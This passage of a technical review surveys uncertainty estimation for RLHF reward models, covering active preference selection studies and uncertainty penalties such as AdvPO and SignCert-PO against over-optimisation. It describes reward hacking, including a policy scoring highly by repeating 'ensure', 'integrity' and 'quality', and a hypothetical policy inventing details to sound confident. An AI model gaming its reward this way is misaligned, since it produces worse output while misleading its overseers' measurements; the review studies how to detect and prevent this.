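Cercola, Capretti and Formentin ran the experiment closest to the method described so far, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Both the policy and the reward model started from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The policy wrote candidate responses to prompts from a dialogue dataset, a selection rule picked two of them, and PairRM, an existing preference model, compared the two in place of a human labeller. They updated the reward model after every 200 comparisons.

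The posterior was a Laplace approximation on a head of about 512 weights. Although the backbone is frozen in the method as described, in this experiment the researchers also trained its last two layers, about six million weights, on the same answers, so the posterior had the double-counting problem described earlier. It also had very little data at the start. With 512 features and fewer than 1,024 comparisons, the head alone can probably fit even random labels perfectly, and five of the seven updates in the smaller experiment came before that point.

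The first response was chosen using a draw from the posterior. The second was chosen using a weighted combination of two scores. One score favoured responses likely to win, and the other was the posterior variance of the probability of beating the first response. The weight α on the first score ranged from 0 (variance only) to 1 (likely winners only). The baseline compared two responses drawn at random from the policy.

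| Choice of pair | Accuracy, 1,400 comparisons | Standard deviation over three runs | Accuracy, 3,500 comparisons (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.596 | 0.001 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.008 | 0.589 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.577 | 0.026 | 0.615 |
| α = 1 | 0.593 | 0.001 | 0.635 |
| Random pair | 0.561 | 0.022 | 0.549 |

With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting beat random pairs by 3.6 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. This is weak evidence because there were three runs and the best setting was picked from five, although all five beat the baseline. With 3,500 comparisons, the gap was 8.6 points, a relative gain of 16% (the paper's text gives 14%).

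The larger gap, 8.6 points, comes from a single run. Sampling error on 1,000 test comparisons is about 1.5 points for each accuracy, so chance in the test set can't easily explain the gap, but accuracy also varies between training runs. That variation seems to have been large, because with two and a half times as many labels, the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.561 to 0.549 and the accuracy for α = 0 fell from 0.596 to 0.587.

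### Why the variance stopped mattering

At the larger budget, the best setting gave no weight to variance in choosing the rival. Cercola and colleagues say this is because the reward model had become less uncertain, so exploration was less useful and comparing strong candidates worked better.

This is plausible, but it weakens the case for using the posterior. At α = 1, uncertainty still affected the first response, which was picked using a random draw from the posterior. But if the posterior had become narrow, that draw would rank the candidates almost as the fitted head does. The procedure would then amount to comparing two responses with high fitted rewards, which an ordinary reward model could also select. The gain over the baseline may have come mainly from not wasting labels on a tiny model's worse outputs.

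The missing control would pick the first response by its fitted reward and the rival by the same score as at α = 1, without using a posterior. If it also reached 0.635, the Laplace approximation would have contributed nothing at this budget.

The same paper has some better evidence that variance can help, but it comes from a numerical problem, finding the minimum of a two-dimensional test function using only comparisons. In 38 runs across different values of α, the search needed the fewest comparisons at α = 0.5.

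### Moderating text with GPT-2

*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline that follows the fitted reward and ignores uncertainty. The task was content moderation, where the learner saw 32 texts at each step and decided whether to publish each one. The reward was 1 for publishing a harmless text, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for holding back any text. These rewards were based on labels in four public datasets of comments, tweets and film reviews, with negative reviews treated as toxic.

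The model was GPT-2 with 124 million weights, all of them trained, and a linear output layer. Each experiment had 100 steps, or 3,200 texts, and 20 runs. The greedy learner took the action with the higher predicted reward. The others used Thompson sampling with one of four posteriors:

- a full Laplace approximation on the last layer,
- a diagonal Laplace approximation over all the layers,
- dropout,
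- an epinet, which is a small extra network that takes the features and a random vector as inputs, so that different vectors give different predictions.

The last-layer Laplace approximation had the lowest regret on all four datasets, with the epinet slightly behind. The diagonal Laplace approximation covered the whole network but did no better than the greedy learner on film reviews. The last-layer method also had the lowest regret when the researchers repeated the hate-speech task with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

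This result is the clearest success for a linear posterior on a language model, even though the method uses a shortcut that should have reduced performance. It adds each new batch's curvature to a running total, H, but never re-embeds the old batches, so part of H always refers to outdated features. Felicioni and colleagues note that the last-layer calculation is exact only within a single batch. Their training loss penalises large changes from the previous weights, which may have kept the features stable enough for the shortcut to work.

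The task is unusually hard for learners that don't explore, however, because they get no information about a comment they don't publish. In the largest dataset 36% of the comments are toxic, so publishing everything earns 0.46 on average, less than the 0.5 from publishing nothing. A greedy learner that learns this average before it can distinguish toxic comments from the rest may stop publishing and learn nothing more. The researchers plotted a run in which the greedy learner got stuck on a poor action. In preference collection, every comparison yields a label, however badly the learner chose it, so the lack of a posterior should matter much less.

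### Information criteria on the last layer

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight rules for choosing which preferences to collect for a reward model. They used two datasets and three language models with between two and eight billion weights. A network transforms the language model's embedding, and a linear layer on top gives the reward. They retrained the network after each batch of labels, but their information calculation covers only the linear layer.

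Two of the rules are versions of D-optimal design. One maximises the determinant of Σ w ΔΔᵀ over the new batch. The other also includes the comparisons already collected in the sum, so it is nearly the same as maximising the determinant of H. Shen and colleagues report that these two rules gave the best and most stable performance across datasets and models.

This result is more informative than a win over random pairs because the comparison included stronger competing rules. One picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, and another picks the pairs with the largest gap in fitted reward. Both need only an ordinary reward model. A third maximises the determinant without the weights w, the shortcut Das and colleagues took. The other two, BatchBALD and coresets, come from the Bayesian and data-summarisation literatures.

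Finding the best batch exactly is intractable, so the method starts from a batch that contains the entire pool and scores each pair by how much the determinant would change if that pair's weight changed slightly. The score is proportional to w ΔᵀM⁻¹Δ, where M is the sum over the pool. Taking the highest-scoring pairs can produce a poor batch. Suppose the pool has 100 pairs that differ only in humour and 20 that differ only in directness, all with w = 0.25. The directness pairs score 0.05 and the humour pairs 0.01, so a batch of 20 would contain only directness pairs. Its determinant would be zero, the lowest possible, while the best batch has ten of each. The paper also describes drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores, which gives about nine directness pairs and eleven humour pairs. This is nearly optimal, so a developer who uses this approximation should draw pairs at random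 rather than take the highest scores.

Shen and colleagues also found that each label was more useful when the rules could pair responses to different prompts. This fits the earlier point that comparing two responses to the same prompt never reveals the value of anything they share. It's less clear that people can sensibly compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a bug fix.

### Small networks on a frozen embedding

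Other groups replace the linear head with several small non-linear networks and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) put ten such networks, each with two layers of 128 units, on the frozen embedding of Gemini Nano. A penalty kept each network near its own random starting point, so the networks stayed different where data were scarce. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels. The researchers ran every method with five random seeds and up to 40,000 comparisons.

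The learner picked two of the 100 candidates that Gemini Nano wrote for each prompt, but never trained the policy. At test time, the system returned the candidate with the highest learned reward, and the measure was how often the simulator preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

They compared four ways of picking the pair:

- passive choice, which takes two random responses;
- Boltzmann choice, which draws two responses at random but strongly favours those with high fitted rewards, using a single network and no uncertainty;
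- infomax, which takes the pair whose win probability varies most between the networks;
- double Thompson sampling, which takes the best response under each of two randomly chosen networks.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that passive choice reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell well behind, probably because it kept choosing comparisons that gave information about responses that had no chance of being the best.

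Boltzmann choice is the control that the Pythia experiment lacked. The researchers tried a wide range of temperatures, from almost always taking the top responses to choosing nearly uniformly, and a variant that always included the top response. None of these performed nearly as well as double Thompson sampling. This suggests that using uncertainty helped in some way beyond favoring good responses.

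Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward model had similar losses on single labels, and that the ensemble was much better only when it had to predict several labels jointly. This largely answers the possible objection that ten networks averaged together may simply predict better than one.

Joint prediction is a useful test of epistemic uncertainty in its own right. Suppose one model puts a pair's win rate at exactly 50%, and another gives equal probability to 10% and 90%. Both predict a 50% chance for the next label, but the first gives a 50% chance that the next two labels agree, and the second gives 82%. If the labels keep agreeing, the second model gets the better score. The test draws two comparisons and repeats them to build a longer batch, so that the same pair is often labeled more than once. The same test could be applied to a Laplace head.

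### Training the policy as labels arrive

A fixed policy limits how much any reward model can achieve. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the policy while collecting labels. Their method, SEA, also puts an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights that summarised online posts, and an existing reward model supplied the preference labels.

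SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons to reach a given win rate as random sampling of pairs from the same evolving policy. It also beat two earlier active exploration methods. One of them, APL, has no posterior and picks pairs by the reward gap that the policy implies.

SEA's advantage comes partly from how it chooses pairs and partly from extra comparisons that its ensemble labels for the policy to train on. In an ablation on the smallest model, active selection did better than random selection without the extra labels, and adding them improved the results further. When the researchers kept the policy fixed, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, progress stopped once the reward model had converged.

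Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules. Double Thompson sampling gave the best responses during collection but the worst final policy. Choosing the most uncertain pair led to a better final policy. The best final policy came from choosing the first response by a Thompson draw and pairing it with the response whose win probability against it was most uncertain. This is the α = 0 rule from the Pythia-70M experiment, where the opposite extreme did better at the larger budget.

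The right rule for choosing pairs seems to depend on what the labels will train, which could explain some of these results. When the policy trains directly on the collected pairs, two responses of similar quality provide a weak training signal, and double Thompson sampling often picks such pairs. In the Gemini experiment, the labels trained only a reward model, which was used to pick the best of 100 responses. That task required labels comparing strong responses of similar quality.

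### A successor with nine billion weights

Dwaracherla's group has since applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They used Gemma models with nine billion weights each for the policy and the reward model, and up to 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to creative writing. A separate reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the labels. They updated the policy and the whole reward model after every 64 comparisons.

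The uncertainty comes from 100 pairs of small networks that take the embedding as input. In each pair, one network keeps its random initial weights fixed and the other learns from the labels. Adding each pair's outputs to the main reward gives 100 versions of the reward, which agree where the labels determine it and differ elsewhere. Only the main head's loss trains the backbone.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the learner picks the pair whose win probability varies most across the 100 versions. This is infomax, the rule that underperformed in 2024. It may work better here because the policy keeps improving, so fewer candidates are poor responses that aren't worth learning about.

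With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. Only part of this tenfold saving comes from using uncertainty, because offline training also collects every label on responses from the original model. A fairer baseline updates the policy and reward model in the same way as the method, but picks two of the 16 responses at random to compare. This baseline also did much better than offline training, and infomax did better still.

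The paper's projected thousandfold saving, in which a million labels match the results of a billion, is much less certain. The offline results stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends them by a factor of 5,000. It assumes that the share of comparisons not yet won falls as a power of the number of labels. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent must be about 2.2 times as large with exploration as without, and that ratio must hold far beyond the data.

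Two examples in the paper suggest that some of the gain may come simply from avoiding near-duplicate responses. One prompt asks whether a sentence about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." These examples come from the initial reward model, before it had seen any labels. At that point the variance comes only from the random starting networks and mostly measures the distance between the two embeddings. For a linear head it would depend only on the length of Δ. Avoiding near-duplicates is clearly worthwhile, but picking the two most distant embeddings would do that without a posterior. Asghari and colleagues don't report that baseline.

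### Linear heads and small networks compared

| Study | Source of the uncertainty | Layers below it | Comparison rule without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cercola and colleagues | Laplace, linear head | Last two trained | Random pair |
| Felicioni and colleagues | Laplace, linear layer | All trained | Highest predicted reward |
| Shen and colleagues | Information matrix, linear layer | Network on the embedding retrained | Closest prediction, largest reward gap |
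| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 10 small networks | Frozen | Random choice favouring good responses |
| Liu and colleagues | Several small networks | Frozen | Random pair, reward gap |
| Asghari and colleagues | 100 pairs of small networks | All trained | Random pair |

None of these studies ran a Laplace head and an ensemble of small networks in the same preference-collection loop. Felicioni and colleagues come closest by comparing a linear posterior with an epinet. The linear posterior did slightly better, but they didn't search widely for a good epinet design.

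The choice between a linear and a non-linear head probably matters less when the backbone is trained. When Asghari and colleagues trained the whole backbone, replacing the linear head with a small network didn't improve their other algorithms. Training can reshape the features until a linear head is good enough, which can't happen when the backbone is frozen. Both groups that froze the backbone used non-linear heads.

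The linear posterior is far smaller than an ensemble of 100 networks. With 4,096 features, its covariance has 8.4 million distinct entries. A network with two layers of 1,024 units on the same embedding has about 5.2 million weights, so 100 of them have over 500 million, all of which need gradient steps after each batch. The obvious experiment is to repeat the 2024 Gemini comparison with a Laplace head in place of the ten networks. The backbone in that comparison is frozen, so its embeddings would not need to be recomputed.

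However, small networks don't recover distinctions that the embedding has lost, because they all take that same embedding as input. Both Gemini papers leave modeling uncertainty in the deeper layers to future work, while PreferenceEKF models it in small networks.

### Simulated labellers

In the experiments with Pythia, Gemini and Gemma, a model answered every query. This was the only practical way to test many rules over thousands of comparisons, but it probably makes the rules look better than they are.

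Both Gemini-based simulators give each response a single score and draw the label from the Bradley-Terry model. The learner assumes the same model, but human populations may not follow it. The simulator also grades the finished system, so a policy that learns the simulator's quirks scores higher for it. The groups argue that using a labeller much larger than the learner makes the test realistic, because people's preferences are also more complicated than the learner's model of them. This addresses the difference in complexity, but the simulator and the learner still come from closely related models made by the same developer, and features that predict one model's judgements may predict people's less well.

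Noise in the labels also affects how the methods rank. The reward model that labelled most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons was deterministic, so more data could remove all of the learner's uncertainty. When they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead, the learning curves became more erratic and the two older exploration methods, APL and XPO, swapped places. APL started fast but random pairs overtook it, while XPO, which had done little for the larger models, finished ahead of random pairs. SEA still performed best.

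The experiments measure budgets in labels, not in the time people spend labeling. Two long answers that differ in substance take longer to judge than two that differ in tone, and a rule that selects uncertain pairs may well choose more of the slow ones. A tenfold reduction in labels could therefore reduce the total wages paid to labelers by less than tenfold.

### A posterior for each user

All these methods learn one reward for everyone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review of reward learning for language models, treats differences between people's preferences as a separate challenge from choosing informative comparisons. The two are connected because apparent label noise in a pool of people may be predictable for each person. In the simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues used, asking the same question twice gives the same answer only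 62% of the time, and they attribute most of this to differences between raters. More data cannot reduce the uncertainty from such disagreement when all raters share one head, but it can when each rater has their own.

A Bayesian last layer extends to individual users with little new mathematics. Give each user a head equal to the shared head θ plus a personal deviation, with a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each weight of the deviation. If there are enough pooled comparisons to determine θ, the user's posterior is an ordinary Laplace fit in which the prior is centred on θ instead of zero:

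H_user = Σ w ΔΔᵀ + I/τ²,

where the sum covers only that user's comparisons.

Suppose the shared weight on directness is 0.84 and τ = 1. Before a new user answers any questions, the averaged probability that they prefer the more direct of two responses one unit apart is 67%. The user then judges eight such pairs and picks the less direct response in six. Their personal weight becomes −0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.58, and the probability falls to 41%. These eight answers would barely change a shared head fitted to thousands of people.

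Storage isn't an obstacle either. A full covariance matrix would take 67 megabytes per user, but it can be rebuilt from the user's Δ vectors whenever it's needed. Eight Δ vectors take up about 131 kilobytes, and rebuilding the matrix from them only requires inverting an 8 × 8 matrix.

Fixed features are a more serious limitation for personal rewards than for a shared one. If half of all users like direct answers and the other half dislike them equally, the more direct response wins 50% of the time in the pooled labels. Representing directness then does not help a backbone predict those labels, and training may remove the feature. If it does, no personal head can recover the preference. Training on pooled preferences thus tends to discard the features on which users disagree. A frozen general-purpose backbone may be the better starting point for personal rewards, even though reward-tuned ones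 better predict the average labeller's choices.

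## Using the uncertainty when optimising a policy

Even with well-chosen comparisons, the reward model will misjudge some responses, and optimisation tends to find them. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while the quality that people would report stalls or falls. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* gives an extreme example in which a policy trained for thousands of steps against a small reward model answered a question about charitable companies by repeating "ensure", "integrity" and "quality". The small reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger one, standing in for human judgement, scored it −0.9.

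Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as the search intensifies: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Where it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

An error bar helps when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, but the score errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of them and 2 for the other half. The highest score then comes from the less reliable half about 97% of the time. If all the errors had the same standard deviation, subtracting a penalty based on it would not change the ranking.

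### Three penalties

Let d be the difference between a response's embedding and that of a reference response to the same prompt. The fitted advantage over the reference is θᵀd, and its posterior variance is dᵀH⁻¹d. A developer can make the score more cautious in three ways:

- subtract k standard deviations, which gives θᵀd − k√(dᵀH⁻¹d);
- subtract c times the variance, which gives θᵀd − c dᵀH⁻¹d;
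- use the worst head θ′ in the confidence region (θ′ − θ)ᵀH(θ′ − θ) ≤ b².

For a single response, scoring with the worst head is equivalent to subtracting b standard deviations. The two methods differ when one head has to score all the responses, as in AdvPO below.

The table uses the two-feature head from the 16 comparisons, with k = c = 1.

| Difference from the reference | Fitted advantage | Minus one standard deviation | Minus the variance |
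|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more direct | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| One unit more direct, two units funnier | 0.84 | −1.22 | −3.39 |
| Four units more direct | 3.34 | 1.43 | −0.32 |

Either penalty is enough to reject the untested humour, but their effects differ for large changes in directness. The advantage and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so under the standard-deviation penalty with k = 1, each extra unit of directness adds 0.36 to the score, without limit. The variance grows with the square of the distance, so under the variance penalty the score peaks at 1.8 units and then falls.

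All three penalties are unnecessary if the posterior is right and the aim is to maximise expected reward, because the fitted mean is then enough. For example, the prior has pulled the weight on humour to zero, so under the posterior jokes are as likely to help as to hurt. Penalising them makes sense if a bad response does more harm than a good one does good, or if the posterior is wrong. The second reason is probably stronger in practice, because text unlike anything labellers have seen is more often worse than better, and a prior centred on zero doesn't reflect that.

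### A coefficient derived from β

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a value for the variance coefficient. It imagines an adversary who replaces the posterior p for a response's reward with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The cautious reward is the lowest value of

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p).

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the adversary's best choice has the same variance and a mean lowered by some amount s. The divergence is then s²/(2v), so the adversary minimises μ − s + βs²/(2v). Setting the derivative to zero gives s = v/β, and the cautious reward is

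μ − v/(2β).

With a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and β = 0.5, the adversary lowers the mean by 2 and incurs a penalty of 1, so the cautious reward is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

The optimistic version starts from the optimal policy, which multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(r/β). Averaging that multiplier over the posterior gives an effective reward of μ + v/(2β), which is 3 in the example. The multiplier is about 7 with the cautious reward, 55 with the mean and 403 with the optimistic reward. The optimistic multiplier is so large because the exponential gives most weight to the possibility that the response is excellent.

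Some older rules for combining several reward models are limits of the same formula. The cautious reward approaches the models' average score as β grows, and their lowest score as β shrinks to zero. Between these limits, the Gaussian version can be very inaccurate. If eight models give a response 3 and two give it −1, then with β = 0.1 the exact cautious reward is −0.84, but the Gaussian formula gives −10.6, far below any model's score. A Bayesian last layer with a Gaussian posterior avoids this particular error.

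The paper reports no experiments, only an illustrative figure of a ten-model ensemble. It uses the same β for the policy's penalty and the adversary's, but says the two play different roles and needn't be equal, which leaves the variance coefficient partly unsettled. With β = 0.05, a value used in the AdvPO experiments below, that coefficient is 10, and the penalised score in the two-feature example would peak at just 0.18 units of extra directness. With a coefficient this large, any mistake in H matters a great deal. For example, leaving out the weights w makes the variance for directness about a quarter of what it should be.

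### Why the penalty needs a reference response

The variance of a single response's score, zᵀH⁻¹z, depends on where the embedding's origin is placed. Penalising this variance can therefore change how responses are ranked without any evidence from labellers.

Suppose the reference response has a humour score of 3, and two candidates, both with a directness score of zero, have humour scores of 4 and 2. The variances of their rewards taken alone are 16 and 4. At β = 0.5, the penalty would favour the less funny response by 12 units of reward, although no labeller has compared responses that differ in humour. Relative to the reference, both candidates' rewards have a variance of 1, so the penalty favours neither, as the evidence warrants.

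*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes a similar correction. It derives a worst-case penalty from the covariance of embeddings of the starting policy's responses, then subtracts a reference vector from the embedding so that the penalty better captures departures from those responses. However, the covariance is computed without preference labels, so a feature that varies widely in the starting policy's responses gets a small penalty even if labellers have never judged it.

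The reference has zero uncertainty by construction, so a cautious policy will tend to stay close to it. A single sampled response could be unusual, so it is safer to use the average embedding of several responses from the starting policy as the reference.

### AdvPO: one worst head for the whole policy

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the worst-head idea to a full policy. Their method, AdvPO, needs only the last-layer embeddings of an existing reward model and its training data. It measures a response's uncertainty as b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), where

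M = λI + Σ zzᵀ,

and the sum covers both responses in every training comparison.

Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. For a given policy, AdvPO looks for the head that minimises θ′ᵀg within the region (θ′ − θ)ᵀM(θ′ − θ) ≤ b². A Lagrange multiplier gives the solution

θ′ = θ − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

and the policy's worst-case advantage is θᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). Training then scores each response with θ′ in place of θ, and θ′ changes as the policy moves.

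Suppose, for the earlier head with H in place of M and b = 1, that the policy's responses are on average one unit more direct and two units funnier than the references. The worst head has weights of 0.72 on directness and −0.97 on humour. Training therefore still rewards directness but now penalises humour, so the policy moves back towards the references' level of humour.

AdvPO is less cautious than a penalty on each response because it averages the embeddings before measuring uncertainty. If half the responses are one unit funnier than their references and the other half one unit less funny, the differences cancel and humour adds no penalty. No single head could make both changes bad, yet a penalty on each response assumes the worst for both. Averaging protects the policy's overall reward, but one user may still receive a response whose reward is very uncertain.

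Zhang and colleagues include reference responses to stop the policy from becoming too pessimistic, and suggest using good human-annotated answers or outputs from the starting policy. Their argument that this helps assumes that the references have a positive true reward on average. Comparisons can't establish that, because they don't determine the reward's zero point. The more secure reason to include references is that they make g a difference between embeddings.

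### What AdvPO's matrix measures

M adds up single embeddings, while H adds up the differences between them. Suppose all 32 responses in the 16 comparisons had a humour score of 3. The differences in humour are then all zero, so under H the weight on humour keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. Under M, the 32 scores count as evidence and the standard deviation falls to 0.08. For directness, the standard deviation is 0.48 under H and 0.33 under M, so M ranks the uncertainty of the two weights in the wrong order. M measures how familiar an embedding is, which is useful for spotting strange text but can give a low uncertainty for a preference that labellers never tested.

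The theorem behind AdvPO assumes an infinitely wide network. It bounds the error in a reward by the uncertainty above plus a constant, which covers error in the features. AdvPO drops the constant because it's the same for every response. In the proof, however, the feature error that the constant bounds depends on the prompt and response, so a policy could still learn to produce responses where that error is large.

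### Results on dialogue and summaries

Zhang and colleagues first used simulated preferences, with a 13-billion-weight reward model supplying the labels and the true reward. The policy and the learned reward model had seven billion weights each. On both Anthropic's HH dialogue data and the TL;DR set of Reddit summaries, uncertainty rose as the gap between the learned and true rewards widened. Ordinary PPO over-optimised the learned reward, while AdvPO largely avoided doing so. The last-layer measure also tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three smaller models, especially on TL;DR. But both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow as a policy drifts, so a simple measure of drift might have done nearly as well.

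They also tried a Gaussian process on the last-layer embeddings. It worked about as well on HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, while the two rewards still agreed.

A second experiment used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the final responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its two judgments conflicted or it rated the responses as tied. The table gives percentages from 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts, with ties left out.

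| Comparison | HH wins | HH losses | TL;DR wins | TL;DR losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against PPO | 33.5 | 27.0 | 50 | 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75 | 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55 | 39 |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67 | 30 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74 | 17 |

On TL;DR, the references seem to account for much of the improvement. AdvPO leads PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO also has the references. Its leads over PPO with references are about 1.9 standard errors on HH and 1.6 on TL;DR. Together, these two leads are reasonable evidence that using the uncertainty helped, though by less than the comparison with ordinary PPO suggests.

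The choice of checkpoint also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, and that checkpoint may well have been over-optimised. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty hadn't kept rising. Ordinary PPO with the same uncertainty requirement would have been a useful control.

### Later tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested AdvPO again in 2026, alongside a new method, SignCert-PO. The ordinary baseline was Dr.GRPO, which scores each response relative to the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that a stronger model preferred to a human-written reference.

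| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
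| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO clearly beat Dr.GRPO in four of the six settings, tied in one and lost in one. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it mainly kept the model from getting worse, and the result was close to the starting model. The researchers tuned every method with the model that later judged it, an advantage a developer wouldn't have. AdvPO's training steps took roughly 50% longer than Dr.GRPO's.

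SignCert-PO computes how far the head's weights would have to move to change the sign of a response's advantage over its group. This distance is the size of the advantage divided by ‖z − z̄‖, where z is the response's embedding and z̄ is the group's average embedding. Responses with a small distance get less weight in the update, or a negative weight. The method needs no training data, but it treats every direction of the head as equally uncertain.

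Dividing the advantage by its standard deviation under a Laplace posterior could work better. In the two-feature example, the advantage of a response one unit more direct than its group has a 4% chance of having the wrong sign. If the response is also two units funnier, the chance is 34%. The advantage divided by its standard deviation differs between these two responses by a factor of 4.3, while SignCert-PO's distance differs by a factor of only 2.2.

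The group average moves with the policy, so SignCert-PO doesn't pull the policy back towards its starting point. This may be why it still needs the ordinary drift penalty. With β = 0.001, the true reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes a related weakness in standard GRPO, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Two responses with scores of 0 and 0.1 get the same advantages, −1 and 1, as two with scores of 0 and 3, even if the smaller difference is well within the reward model's error. The paper reports less reward hacking when training takes uncertainty into account.

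### Laplace-LoRA reward models

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* uses the linearised Laplace approximation described earlier to put a posterior on the LoRA adapter weights, so the reward variance can include some uncertainty about the features. This variance is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is their posterior covariance.

The experiment used a Pythia policy with 1.4 billion weights, a reward model with 70 million, and a second reward model with 7 billion as the simulated human. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. As n grew in the best-of-n search, the responses chosen by the ordinary reward model eventually scored worse with the simulated human. Subtracting either the standard deviation or the variance from the reward gave considerably better choices, and the variance perhaps worked slightly better.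 An ensemble also did much better than the single model, and adding Laplace variances to the ensemble helped further.

The experiment didn't include a last-layer version, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from including the adapters. That comparison would be easy to run with the same 12.5 million responses. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

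### A predicted spread is not a posterior

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, put five heads on a shared eight-billion-parameter model. Each head predicts a mean and standard deviation for the reward. The policy is trained to maximise a weighted average of the most confident head's reward and the worst-case reward across the heads.

The predicted standard deviation is an output of fixed weights trained to describe the spread of the training rewards, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the weights and need not rise on unfamiliar responses. A posterior variance comes from the weights that the data leave undetermined. Differences between the five heads may also reflect some uncertainty about the weights.

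After 800 training steps, giving the confident head a weight of 0.4 raised average benchmark accuracy by 2.4 points over using that head alone, and a weight of 0.6 raised it by 2.0 points. Training on the lowest of the five rewards also beat training on the highest in 12 of 16 benchmarks. Part of the benefit may come from weaker optimisation, since taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards. In a test with random rewards, Yan and colleagues found that a single random reward did the most damage, the minimum of several did less, and a constant reward did the least. A control with a larger β would help separate the effect of caution about uncertain responses from the effect of smaller updates in general.

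### When the penalty stays small

The most serious failure occurs when optimisation exploits an error that the embedding doesn't capture. Suppose a policy can sound more confident by leaving out caveats and inventing details. If the backbone represents confidence but not whether the details are true, the score rises with confidence, and the variance stays small because labellers have judged many confident answers. Because of this feature collapse, the uncertainty penalty doesn't discourage the policy from inventing details, although it does discourage less familiar exploits.

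More data of the same kind can make this worse. Suppose there are 1,600 comparisons instead of 16, with the same 75% win rate for responses one unit more direct. With c = 1, the variance-penalised score now rises until a response is about 165 units more direct than the reference. No labeller has seen a response that direct, but the score keeps rising that far because the model assumes reward is linear in directness and the extra data makes the slope estimate very precise.

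Best-of-n failures also suggest that uncertainty about the head isn't the whole problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies cautious selection when the true reward is linear and the embeddings are Gaussian. The best possible average reward from n samples is then the standard deviation of the true reward times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. A mistaken linear head that has a correlation of 0.6 with the true reward achieves 60% of this, so going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the true reward from 1.5 to 2.3 standard deviations. An inaccurate head slows the improvement in this setting but doesn't reverse it. When the true reward falls, the likely causes include missing features, a reward that isn't linear in the features, and unusual embeddings at the extremes.

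Ensembles have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a 2024 finding that they still exploit misleading features when all members agree on them. Its own tests give some support for considering the head alone, since SignCert-PO's distance had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well a response's sign survived random changes to the whole reward model. But random changes to the weights are unlikely to reveal a distinction that the backbone never learned.

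### Fresh labels on optimised responses

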